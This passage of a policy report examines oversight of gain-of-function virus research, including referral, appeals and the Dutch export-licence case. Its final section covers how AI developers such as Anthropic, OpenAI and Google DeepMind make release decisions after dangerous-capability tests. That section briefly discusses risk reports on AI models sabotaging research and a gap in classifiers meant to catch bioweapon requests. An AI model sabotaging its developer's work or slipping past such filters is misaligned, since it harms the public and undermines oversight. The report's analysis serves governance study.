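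The count could be low because few scientists wanted to do such experiments, especially after a three-year pause, or because the prospect of review changed projects before they reached the panel. The institute's committee could tell applicants to accept department review, remove the relevant experiments or submit something else, and many would choose one of the last two to avoid months of delay. In that case the panel influenced more projects than it reviewed. More worryingly, the institute may have failed to refer projects that qualified.

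In its 2023 report, GAO could not rule this out. The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that it could mean more likely than not, while others might read it as certain. An experiment with a 60% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen would go to the panel only under the first reading. One with a 30% chance would not go under either, although the panel should surely review an experiment that likely to create a virus that could cause a pandemic.

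NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were clear, but HHS and CDC officials disagreed. The institute had also written its own guidance for staff, which GAO took as a sign that staff needed more help. The guidance was at least cautious, telling staff to include a project when they were unsure.

GAO also criticised HHS for not disclosing the panel members' qualifications or explaining how they applied the criteria. Officials answered that staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research, and that unfunded proposals contained researchers' intellectual property. Both concerns are legitimate, but a department could still state that its panel includes, for example, three virologists and a biosafety officer. Wolinetz, who helped to run the system, considers confidentiality a major weakness of reviewing projects before funding, even though that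 is the best time to change or refuse them.

GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and publish more about the panel's membership and methods. HHS did not say whether it agreed, and by December 2025 it had not implemented either recommendation.

### NSABB's proposal for a wider net

NIH had asked NSABB in February 2022 to evaluate the same framework. The board's working groups presented their draft, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), nine days after GAO's report came out. On 27 January the board voted for it. The draft would require federal departments to review any research that could make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, and would expand the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen to include moderately transmissible or virulent ones, according to *Plan for More Oversight of Pathogen-Related Research Passes Hurdle* (2023).

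The case for including moderate dangers is that a virus that killed only 0.2% of the people it infected would still cause two million deaths if it infected a billion. Reviewers might well hesitate to call such a virus "highly virulent", so a project to create it could have gone without department review under the 2017 definition.

If a wider definition raised a panel's caseload from one new case in five years to 100 a year, the panel would need more staff or would take longer over each case. Most of the additional projects would probably be harmless, but their researchers would still have to wait. NSABB's approach works best with a quick first screening, in which somebody outside the funding institute can clear an obviously safe project within days.

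In May 2024 the White House adopted a broader policy that merged the P3CO and dual-use rules, covered many more agents and made the department-level review somewhat more independent. Executive Order 14292 called for replacing it a year later, before agencies had much experience with it. The replacement was the July 2026 policy, which includes attestations and audits.

### The vetting of the Wuhan project

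Several of the most bitter disputes about oversight have concerned projects that no national panel reviewed. In each, much of the argument was about whether anyone had been required to refer the project to one.

NIH decided that the funding pause did not apply to EcoHealth's coronavirus research in Wuhan, and it attached a growth limit to the work. Government emails that U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit begin in May 2016, when EcoHealth reported that its partners had already built two hybrid coronaviruses and wanted to make more. NIH staff who managed the grant noticed the possible conflict with the pause and asked for an explanation.

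Daszak replied for EcoHealth on 8 June. He argued that the pause did not cover the hybrids because they were "SARS-like" viruses, not SARS. He added that nobody had shown that the main strain could infect people, and that an earlier study had found a related hybrid to be less harmful than SARS. The proposed MERS-like hybrids, he wrote, were unlikely to cause disease because they were too distant from the known virus. U.S. Right to Know points out that he did not mention another conclusion the same researchers had published three months earlier, that viruses like the main strain could infect humans directly.

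On 30 June the programme officer, Erik Stemmy, summarised the plan for more than a dozen colleagues and asked if they had concerns. After a reminder, Linda Lambert, who headed the institute's respiratory diseases branch, replied that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments but thought Daszak's promise to stop was an adequate safeguard. Several colleagues briefly agreed. NIH sent its approval on 7 July.

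The most searching questions came after that letter. Irene Glowinski, a deputy director of one of the institute's divisions, asked whether NIH needed to check the Wuhan laboratory's containment. Another official, Dennis Dixon, thought they might have to consult the CDC, because one hybrid contained a gene from SARS, which was on the select agent list. He then concluded that a single gene "should be OK" if it was not the sole cause of the disease, and nobody consulted the CDC.

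Daszak and Anthony Fauci, then the institute's head, later told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition of gain-of-function research covered by the pause. Critics such as Richard Ebright say they plainly did. Under the pause's wording, the answer depended on whether a SARS-like virus counted as SARS and on what a reasonable virologist would have predicted in 2016. The later result in mice does not settle either question, because experiments can have unexpected results.

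The defenders' reading of the rule is therefore arguable, and the staff deserve credit for raising the issue. Their procedure was harder to defend. They relied on predictions from the person who wanted the grant, and the reviewers worked for the institute that was paying. When Dixon reached a question that belonged to another agency, he answered it himself, although asking the CDC would have taken only a short message.

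### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid virus they had made by giving the original strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of Omicron, then the dominant variant. They wanted to learn which part of the virus made Omicron less severe. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the original strain killed all of those it infected and Omicron killed none.

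News outlets ran headlines saying that the university had created a deadlier virus. An official at NIH's infectious-disease institute said the university had not told the institute about the experiments, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss them beforehand. The university answered that its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the work. It said it had no duty to inform NIH, because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIH's money had only helped develop tools. It also pointed out that the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain.

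That last argument is correct but incomplete, and the mice were of a kind unusually vulnerable to the virus, so 80% is no guide to human deaths. Whether the scientists had "enhanced" a virus depended on which parent strain they compared the hybrid with. The danger also depends on how widely a virus spreads. In an invented example, one strain would infect 10 million people and kill 1% of them, while a second would infect 100 million and kill 0.1%, so each would cause 100,000 deaths. A hybrid that spread like the second and killed 0.8% would cause 800,000 deaths, even though it was less lethal than the first. Nobody showed that Boston's hybrid would behave like this, but the possibility was a good reason for people outside the university to examine the design before the experiment.

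No federal rule automatically sent the case to a national body. Select-agent rules did not cover the ordinary COVID-19 virus. GAO reports that HHS had been reluctant to list it because the extra inspections and paperwork would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories during the pandemic, and the law allowed the department to waive those requirements for only 60 days. P3CO applied only to research that HHS was being asked to fund. If the university was right about the funding, the rules allowed it to keep the decision local, which is a flaw in the rules. NIH's draft biosafety policy would make the funding dispute moot, because it covers all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH funding. Referral to NIH would still depend on whether the hybrid counted as an agent without a recommended containment level.

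### The mpox proposal

The dispute over mpox involved NIH's own laboratories. In September 2022 Bernard Moss, a veteran poxvirus researcher at NIH's infectious-disease institute, described a plan to move genes from a deadlier form of the mpox virus into the milder form then spreading around the world, to find out what made the first form worse. According to GAO, the deadlier form has a fatality rate of about 10% and is a select agent. The milder form is rarely fatal and is not a select agent.

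Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee began an inquiry. In a June 2024 report, their staff wrote that NIH had approved the experiment in 2015 and that officials had misled the committee by denying for more than a year that anyone had formally proposed it. NIH and HHS answered that the experiment had never taken place and that Moss's team had only moved genes in the opposite direction. The staff complained that the agencies had not produced documents to prove this.

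The inquiry exposed a weakness in the system even if the experiment never happened. As in Boston, people could disagree about whether the resulting virus would count as enhanced, because it might be far more dangerous than its milder parent but no more dangerous than a virus that already existed in nature. Here, though, NIH employed the scientist, paid for the work and ran the committee that would decide whether to send it on for further review. NIH did not require that committee to check NIH scientists' proposals for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until it changed its policy in September 2022.

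The date of the approval also matters, because the P3CO framework did not exist in 2015. An approval without an expiry date can remain valid after the rules change, so a project can be exempt from a later requirement because it was proposed early. The three-year limit in NIH's draft would largely prevent this.

### Who decides whether to refer

Escalation worked in the Wisconsin case once it reached NIH, because NIH had no stake in the committee's answer and could impose its own. Escalation most often failed at the previous step, referral, because the decision to refer a case usually fell to those who would lose most from it: the researcher who faced a delay, the university that wanted the grant, or the institute that wanted the results.

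The incentive to avoid referral can affect even honest scientists. Suppose that a referral would delay a project by six months, and that a scientist who wrongly fails to refer it has a 5% chance of being caught. A purely selfish scientist would refer the project only if the penalty were worse than losing ten years of work. Most scientists are more conscientious than that. But a scientist who would rather not refer a project, and who has to interpret a phrase like "reasonably anticipated", will tend to read it in a way that makes referral unnecessary. Daszak may have been sincere in distinguishing between SARS and SARS-like viruses, but the distinction was certainly convenient for him.

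Harsher penalties are one response, but they would also punish honest mistakes. Letting more people refer cases would be less burdensome. At NIH's institute, a programme officer had to notice a case and then a committee had to agree to send it on. If each recognised 80% of the cases that qualified, and their mistakes were independent, only 64% would reach the panel, compared with 96% if either could refer a case alone. The right to refer could also extend to a biosafety officer or to the outside members of a local committee, who have less to lose from a delay.

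Referral also needs to be quick and easy for simple questions. If a national body answered simple questions about scope within a week, local committees would have much less reason to avoid asking. It could publish the answers, as NIH proposes to do for containment, so that other committees would know what falls within scope. Some referrals would be unnecessary, but each would take only a few days, far less than the years of hearings and lawsuits over cases that nobody referred.

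## Appeals by researchers

In an appeal, the party that a decision went against challenges it. NSABB's second vote on the H5N1 papers was not an appeal, because the government requested it rather than the researchers.

Appeals take three forms, which correct different kinds of mistake. The same committee may hear the researcher again, which helps if it misread the application or lacked some data. A different body may decide the case from scratch, which can also correct bias or poor judgement. A court may check only whether the reviewers followed the law. If they did not, the judge will usually send the case back, and the committee can refuse the project again for a lawful reason.

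Suppose a committee refuses a project because its members fear that a weakened virus could regain its strength. New data might change their minds. But if they think nobody should do such experiments, a second hearing before the same people will probably fail. A court is unlikely to help either, since judges rarely decide whether an experiment is worth its risks, so the researcher's only real hope is to appeal to a different review body.

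### How a university hears an appeal

*IBC Application Appeals by the Principal Investigator* (Cox, 2009) sets out the appeals procedure at Mississippi State University. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, can appeal a decision of the biosafety committee by writing to its chair. The chair puts the appeal on the agenda for the next meeting and invites the scientist to defend it in person. If waiting could cost the scientist funding, the chair may call a separate meeting. The biosafety officer then sends the scientist the decision in writing.

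A scientist rejected a second time can appeal to the institutional official, who at Mississippi State is the vice president for research. The official can ask the committee to reconsider, which means it could review the same project three times, but the official "cannot approve research that has not been approved by the IBC".

An appeal to the same committee that refused the project is quick, and the scientist can clear up a misunderstanding face to face. But it brings in no new reviewers, and the members who refused the project can still vote on the appeal.

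At the University of Hawaii, the biosafety committee's answer to an appeal is final. The university's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Operating Policies and Procedures* (2022) tells researchers to appeal in writing and address the specific concerns in the committee's memo. The committee, which normally meets monthly, decides at its next scheduled meeting. The appeal clause mentions projects marked "not approved" or "deferred", both of which mean the committee wants more information. It does not mention "disapproved", the label for a project the committee has ended, for example because the university could not do it safely. Read literally, the clause gives no appeal against the most serious outcome, although this may be a drafting mistake.

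Some universities may have no written appeal procedure. The table of contents of Arizona State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Policies and Procedures Manual* (2022) lists no section on appeals. But the university strongly encourages researchers to attend the meeting where the committee first discusses their project, so they can answer objections before the vote.

### The rule against overriding a refusal

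Hawaii's administrators, like Mississippi State's official, cannot approve a project that the committee has refused. They can only add restrictions to an approved project or, in extreme cases, stop it. A similar US regulation, 45 CFR 46.112, covers research on people. Officials may reject a study that an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects research participants, has approved, but they may not approve a study without the board's approval.

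A related provision requires an IRB to give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond. NIH's draft biosafety policy (2026) is meant to make biosafety committees more consistent with IRBs, but it neither provides for an appeal nor requires committees to explain refusals to the researcher.

The main argument for the one-way rule is that university officials have a stake in whether research is approved. A large grant brings the university money and prestige, and the official responsible for research may have spent months helping to win it. If that official could overturn a refusal, well-funded scientists would have less reason to satisfy the committee.

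The rule also affects which mistakes are more common. Suppose a committee reviews 100 projects, ten of which are too dangerous to allow, and judges 90% of each kind correctly. It wrongly refuses nine acceptable projects and wrongly approves one dangerous one. Now suppose an equally accurate official, whose mistakes are independent of the committee's, reconsiders all 18 refusals. The official would approve about eight of the nine acceptable projects and about one of the nine dangerous ones, so mistaken refusals would fall from nine to about one and mistaken approvals would rise from one to about two.

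In this example, overriding refusals does more good than harm only if approving a dangerous project is less than nine times as bad as losing an acceptable one. The ratio could be far higher than nine for work that might start a pandemic, which supports the one-way rule, but it might be lower than nine for a dispute about a minor infection that doctors can easily treat.

The case against the rule is that nobody at the university can correct a committee's serious mistake. Members may not understand an unusual project, or may refuse it because they dislike the applicant. They also risk less personally by refusing a project than by approving one that later goes wrong. Nor does the rule fully protect the committee from pressure. At Arizona State, the institutional official appoints members for renewable one-year terms and evaluates them annually, so an official could replace members who refuse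 too many projects.

The argument about officials' interests is convincing, but it does not rule out an appeal to somebody else. A panel of biosafety experts from other universities would have less reason to favour the applicant and would know more than a vice president. If the panel judged 99% of projects correctly, letting it override refusals would be worthwhile as long as approving a dangerous project was less than 99 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one.

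### The Dutch licence to publish

The H5N1 dispute is a rare case in which courts reviewed a restriction on publishing research about an undemonstrated hazard. Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but lacked the legal power, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, which includes an interview with the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen. Slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, describe an export licence as "the only instrument available".

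A European regulation of 2009 requires a licence to export goods and information that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Dutch government counted publication in *Science*, an American journal, as an export. Fouchier claimed the regulation's exemption for basic research. Van der Bruggen points out that at other times Fouchier had described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds more like applied research.

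In mid-April 2012 Fouchier said he would submit the revised paper without an export licence (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, 2012). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He soon applied for the licence under protest. On 27 April the responsible minister told parliament by letter that the government would grant it and had taken NSABB's favourable advice into account (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012).

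Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the requirement itself. It raised an objection with the government and went to court when the government rejected it, according to the European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015). DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports that the centre already had its licence but considered the case a point of principle.

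On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, partly because of a UN Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* explained that the ruling meant similar studies in the Netherlands would also need a licence. Erasmus appealed in November, according to KFF's *ScienceInsider Reports On Dutch Court Case Involving Sensitive Bird Flu Research*.

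On 15 July 2015, according to The Trench, the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem court's ruling, although UNODA's slides give the date as 22 June. The appeal court held that the Haarlem court should not have taken the case, because Erasmus had already received the licence.

The only judgment in the government's favour no longer had any force, so its belief that the litigation had vindicated its approach is hard to accept. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or applied, or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. It also remained unclear whether scientists would need a licence to publish in a European journal available online outside Europe, or to describe their results at a conference.

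The outcome means that researchers who apply for a licence and get it cannot challenge the requirement, while those who publish without one risk prison. Van der Bruggen advised going to court before applying, but few scientists could hold back a paper for as long as this case took. The Haarlem ruling came almost 17 months after the licence, and the final ruling another 22 months later.

American courts can hear some disputes that are already over if the same kind of dispute is likely to recur and would always end before a court could decide it. A similar exception might have let the Amsterdam court decide whether the government could demand a licence.

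The government had meanwhile asked KNAW, the Dutch national academy of sciences, who should assess such research and how. Van der Bruggen, who had worked for the academy, said it recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted this decision, and van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

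### Challenging a funder

Researchers have more rights to challenge a funder after they receive a grant than before. The table lists the main routes of appeal in the United States.

| Decision | Where the researcher or institution can go | Best likely result |
|---|---|---|
| NIH declines to fund a project | NIH, but only over flaws in the scientific review | Another review |
| NIH terminates a grant because the institution broke its terms | A committee within NIH, then an appeals board at HHS | NIH restores the grant |
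| NIH suspends a grant | No formal appeal, but the institution can show that it has met NIH's conditions | NIH lifts the suspension |
| HHS proposes to bar an organisation from federal funding | The official who proposed it, then a federal court | No ban, or a shorter one |
| An agency classifies a project as prohibited under the July 2026 policy | The policy names nobody | None stated |

An applicant can appeal an NIH review on the grounds that the reviewers were biased, had a conflict of interest, lacked expertise or made factual mistakes. A difference of scientific opinion is not grounds for appeal, so many disputes about undemonstrated hazards do not qualify. For example, if reviewers think an experiment has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous virus and the applicant thinks the chance is 0.1%, neither has made an obvious factual mistake.

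The legal form of a decision can determine whether an appeal is possible. NIH terminated EcoHealth's coronavirus grant in April 2020, and EcoHealth appealed. In July NIH withdrew the termination but suspended the grant until EcoHealth met a list of conditions, and told EcoHealth it could not appeal the suspension. The suspension lasted almost three years. In the 2023 audit described earlier, the HHS inspector general found that the original termination had been improper.

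EcoHealth had more formal protection when HHS moved to bar it from federal funding, a step called debarment. HHS needed only "adequate evidence" to suspend the organisation immediately in May 2024. To debar it, the department had to show that a cause for debarment probably existed. EcoHealth then had to show that it was a responsible organisation and that a ban was unnecessary.

Under the federal rules, the official who proposes a debarment also decides it and hears any request to reconsider. A debarred organisation can sue, but the court mainly considers whether the official followed the law and had a reasonable basis for the decision. In EcoHealth's case, a court would have examined the missed report and the missing notebooks more readily than the danger of the hybrid viruses.

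It is reasonable to give rejected grant applicants less protection, because nobody has a right to a grant and NIH turns down tens of thousands of applications a year. But a finding that a project is too dangerous differs from a low score, because other agencies may follow it and the scientist cannot overcome it by writing a better application. Researchers could have a right to challenge the safety finding without gaining a right to the money.

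The 2026 policy gives researchers no right to have the new panel check an agency's classification of their project. The panel reviews only "potential" cases, so a project that an agency places in the prohibited class may never reach these independent reviewers, even though its researchers have the most to lose. The United States Government left the panel to write its own charter and procedures, which could include such a right.

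Penalties may be easier to appeal than decisions about projects. Both the 2026 policy and NIH's draft biosafety policy tie penalties to existing federal rules, so an institution that loses its funding for a violation may be able to use the existing appeals. A scientist whom the government accuses of a false attestation could therefore have more protection than one who honestly declares a project and loses it.

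### A neutral arbiter

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling access to new data that could help AI models design more dangerous pathogens, with an independent appeal for access decisions. As a warning, they cite the NIH committees that decide who may use people's genetic data. These committees can take months, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is "difficult or impossible". The paper adds that many IRBs' decisions are also hard to challenge.

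Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. Both scientists and committees could appeal adverse decisions to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the Department of Health and Human Services and the Environmental Protection Agency already provide appeals to independent tribunals.

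Their proposal also calls for rules that leave little room for personal judgement, which would make the appeal work much better. An appeal body can check whether a committee correctly applied a rule that names the virus families and types of data it covers. But when a rule depends on whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", the appeal body can only replace the committee's guess with its own. New kinds of experiment will often fall under vaguer rules, because nobody can list them in advance.

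Neutral experts would also be hard to find. In the H5N1 dispute, the people who knew most about the experiments tended to do similar work. A panel could combine specialists from neighbouring fields with members experienced in weighing evidence, and question experts from the same field as witnesses.

A guaranteed timeline also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Automatic approval would protect researchers from delay, but it could let a dangerous project proceed because a panel was busy. When the possible harm is irreversible, passing the case to a second panel with its own short deadline would be safer.

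### Who can appeal an approval

Most of these procedures give a right of appeal only to researchers or their institutions. Mississippi State limits it to principal investigators, and Hawaii's appeal clause covers only projects that the committee has delayed. Bloomfield and colleagues would let both scientists and committees appeal, but they do not propose a right of appeal for people an approved project might endanger.

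A laboratory technician or neighbour who thinks the committee has made a mistake has weaker protections than a researcher, and cannot require anybody to decide again. Hawaii sends public comments on its committee's actions to NIH, together with the committee's response. At Arizona State, any committee member can require the full committee to consider a project due to go to a single reviewer, and the biosafety officer can suspend work that poses an immediate threat.

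This one-sided right makes mistaken approvals relatively more common if the appeal goes to a different body. In the earlier example, reconsidering only the refusals raised the number of dangerous projects approved from one to about two. Suppose objectors could also challenge ten approvals: the dangerous project that the committee let through and nine acceptable ones. An equally accurate appeal body would probably stop the dangerous project but also about one acceptable project, so mistaken approvals would fall back to about one and mistaken refusals would rise from about one to about two.

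The effect is smaller at Mississippi State, where appeals return to the same committee. Even there, only researchers who lose have a reason to point out the committee's mistakes, so over time its members will hear far more about being too strict than too lenient.

Outsiders have occasionally used the courts instead. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to release bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued, arguing that NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. A judge blocked the experiment in 1984, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 1985 (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*). The courts found NIH's assessment inadequate but did not rule that the bacteria were dangerous. Field tests went ahead in 1987 and caused no known harm.

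The lawsuit forced a closer look at a hazard nobody had demonstrated, but it also delayed apparently safe research for years. It relied on a law about federal agencies' environmental decisions, so it offered no general way to challenge a university committee.

The strongest objection to letting outsiders appeal is that opponents could challenge every project. If they challenged all 82 approvals in the example, the appeal body would wrongly stop about eight acceptable projects, almost as many as the committee first refused. The right to appeal therefore needs a screening step. An objector could have 30 days to show that the hazard is plausible, the threshold suggested earlier for critics. A sensible starting group would be biosafety officers, laboratory staff, the committee's outside members and local health departments, because they are close enough to notice a problem and most have little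 to gain from the grant. Work could usually continue during the appeal, with a short hold only where the feared harm would be irreversible.

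## How AI developers decide after dangerous-capability evaluations

A biosafety committee is separate from the scientists it reviews, though it may be close to them. When an AI developer suspects that a new model is dangerous, the developer itself chooses the tests, sets the threshold, decides whether the model has crossed it, and earns money if the model goes on sale. Some laws now require the developer to explain its decision.

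Developers publish their rules for these decisions in frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Nine also gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The dangers they most often covered were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

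### The rules at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was apparently still current in early December. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table uses the versions in force when METR made its comparison in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show what | Staff assess the risks in a published report and explain whether the benefits justify them | Staff judge whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold; if so, they must show that the safeguards work | Staff judge whether a model has reached a "critical capability level"; if so, they must make a safety case |
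| How strongly | The company recommends a "strong argument" for the whole industry but does not bind itself to provide one | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | An internal body must find the safety case adequate |
| If the tests are inconclusive | Two executives decide | An advisory group can ask for more evidence or recommend treating the model as High | An early warning leads to further assessment and a response plan |
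| Who signs | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust as well | Company leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation; a board committee oversees them | Internal governance councils |

None of these standards sets a numerical threshold, so a "sufficiently" small risk could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. The executives who choose between them also have to consider sales.

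OpenAI and Google DeepMind require evidence that special safeguards work only once staff conclude that a model has reached the threshold. The company may not then release the model until someone provides that evidence. Much of the argument is therefore about classification, as it was during the funding pause for virus research. Anthropic's current rule is closer to weighing risks against benefits.

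The outcome also depends on what the testers compare a model with. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Suppose novices had a 1% chance of making a known weapon with the tools of 2021, 5% with the AI models already on sale and 6% with a new one. The new model adds 5 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 1 over the models already on sale.

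The smaller figure is the relevant one for a single decision, as it was for the H5N1 papers, where the question was how much publication added to the danger. But if five companies each add 1 point in turn, the total rises by 5 points even though no company made a large difference. A fixed baseline prevents this. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can justify a decision by comparing its own models with its competitors', but if the comparison plays a major part, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must approve.

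### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement that staff make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, because it said fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to release a model under ordinary safeguards. If the case failed, the default was stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe until such safeguards were in place.

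Showing that a model was below a capability threshold became harder as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage.

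Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Its recommendations for all developers are stricter, and the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. It seeks outside review of those reports but must obtain a full review only in certain cases.

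Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the risk of catastrophe and two rivals add 1 point each. If the careful one pauses and its rivals speed up until they add 1.3 points each, the total rises from 2.5 to 2.6. If they add only 1.1 points each, the total falls to 2.2 and the pause is worthwhile. Whether a pause reduces the total risk therefore depends on how rivals would respond, which nobody has measured.

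The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their precautions before continuing.

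If the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, neither duty applies and work can continue. Such evidence will often be inconclusive in a close race between secretive companies. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of showing that their safeguards are strong, the chance that all four will is only 41%. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, as a clarification in April 2026 made explicit, but this freedom does not put a burden on anyone.

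Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, included the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments in a list of reasons to doubt the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the list and reprints the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological questions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over "commitments that won't be followed in practice" and welcomes the greater transparency. But it notes that the new system still relies largely on the company's own reporting, and warns that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

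GovAI is right that an honest weak rule is better than a strong one the company would abandon under pressure. But Anthropic's argument about competitors has no natural limit, because every developer can make it about the others. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a responsible developer pauses and others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before the problem appeared, at about the time the affirmative case was becoming difficult to make. The earlier policy was never as binding as it sounded, because it had always allowed revisions.

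### Releases without a clear answer

In 2025 all three companies released models without having established whether the models could help with biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic went first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. In one of its trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 would add significantly to it. The model would have passed if the rule at the time had required staff to show that it was dangerous, but the rule required them to show that it was well below the threshold. Because the trial was small, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8, and staff could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore released it with stricter filters and better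 protection against theft.

OpenAI reached a similar result in July. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. In February 2026 it extended the approach to cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

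Google DeepMind uses an early-warning threshold below the critical level that requires a full safety case. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's knowledge of some weapons scenarios was enough to reach the early-warning threshold. The company had not established that the model had reached the critical level, and released it to paying subscribers with additional safeguards.

In each case the company treated the model as hazardous until shown otherwise, but it released the model with safeguards instead of holding it back. This was a reasonable compromise if the safeguards worked. Customers got the product, and if the classification was mistaken, the harm to them was little more than some refused questions. Later evidence offers some support for the caution. In October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in further trials and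 had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Amodei was defending his company at the time, but his claim gives critics more reason to worry about its products.

The compromise fails if the safeguards have gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, reports that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Even a partial gap matters. If a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it checks but misses a tenth of the traffic entirely, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 14.5%. A precautionary release therefore needs somebody to keep checking the safeguards, which a threshold test before release does not do.

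### Reviewers who accept the conclusion and reject the argument

METR has been Anthropic's most persistent outside reviewer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the company's argument that its models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. Anthropic revised its report during the process, and METR revised its review. METR (March 2026) then published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public text.

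The disagreement was sharper in May. Anthropic's February risk report had argued, partly from a survey of employees who used its models, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from those models automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and answers to such surveys were hard to calibrate. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR's more basic objection was that the report overlooked how AI could dangerously speed up research long before it replaced the researchers.

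A small survey is weak evidence. Even if all of 15 randomly chosen employees answered no, as many as 18% of the whole staff might have answered yes, by the formula used earlier for clean tests. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence.

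Anthropic prepared changes, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the conclusion inadequately supported. A regulator who thought an applicant had reached the right answer by a bad argument could return the application, but METR could only publish its opinion. By then the model had been on sale for about three months.

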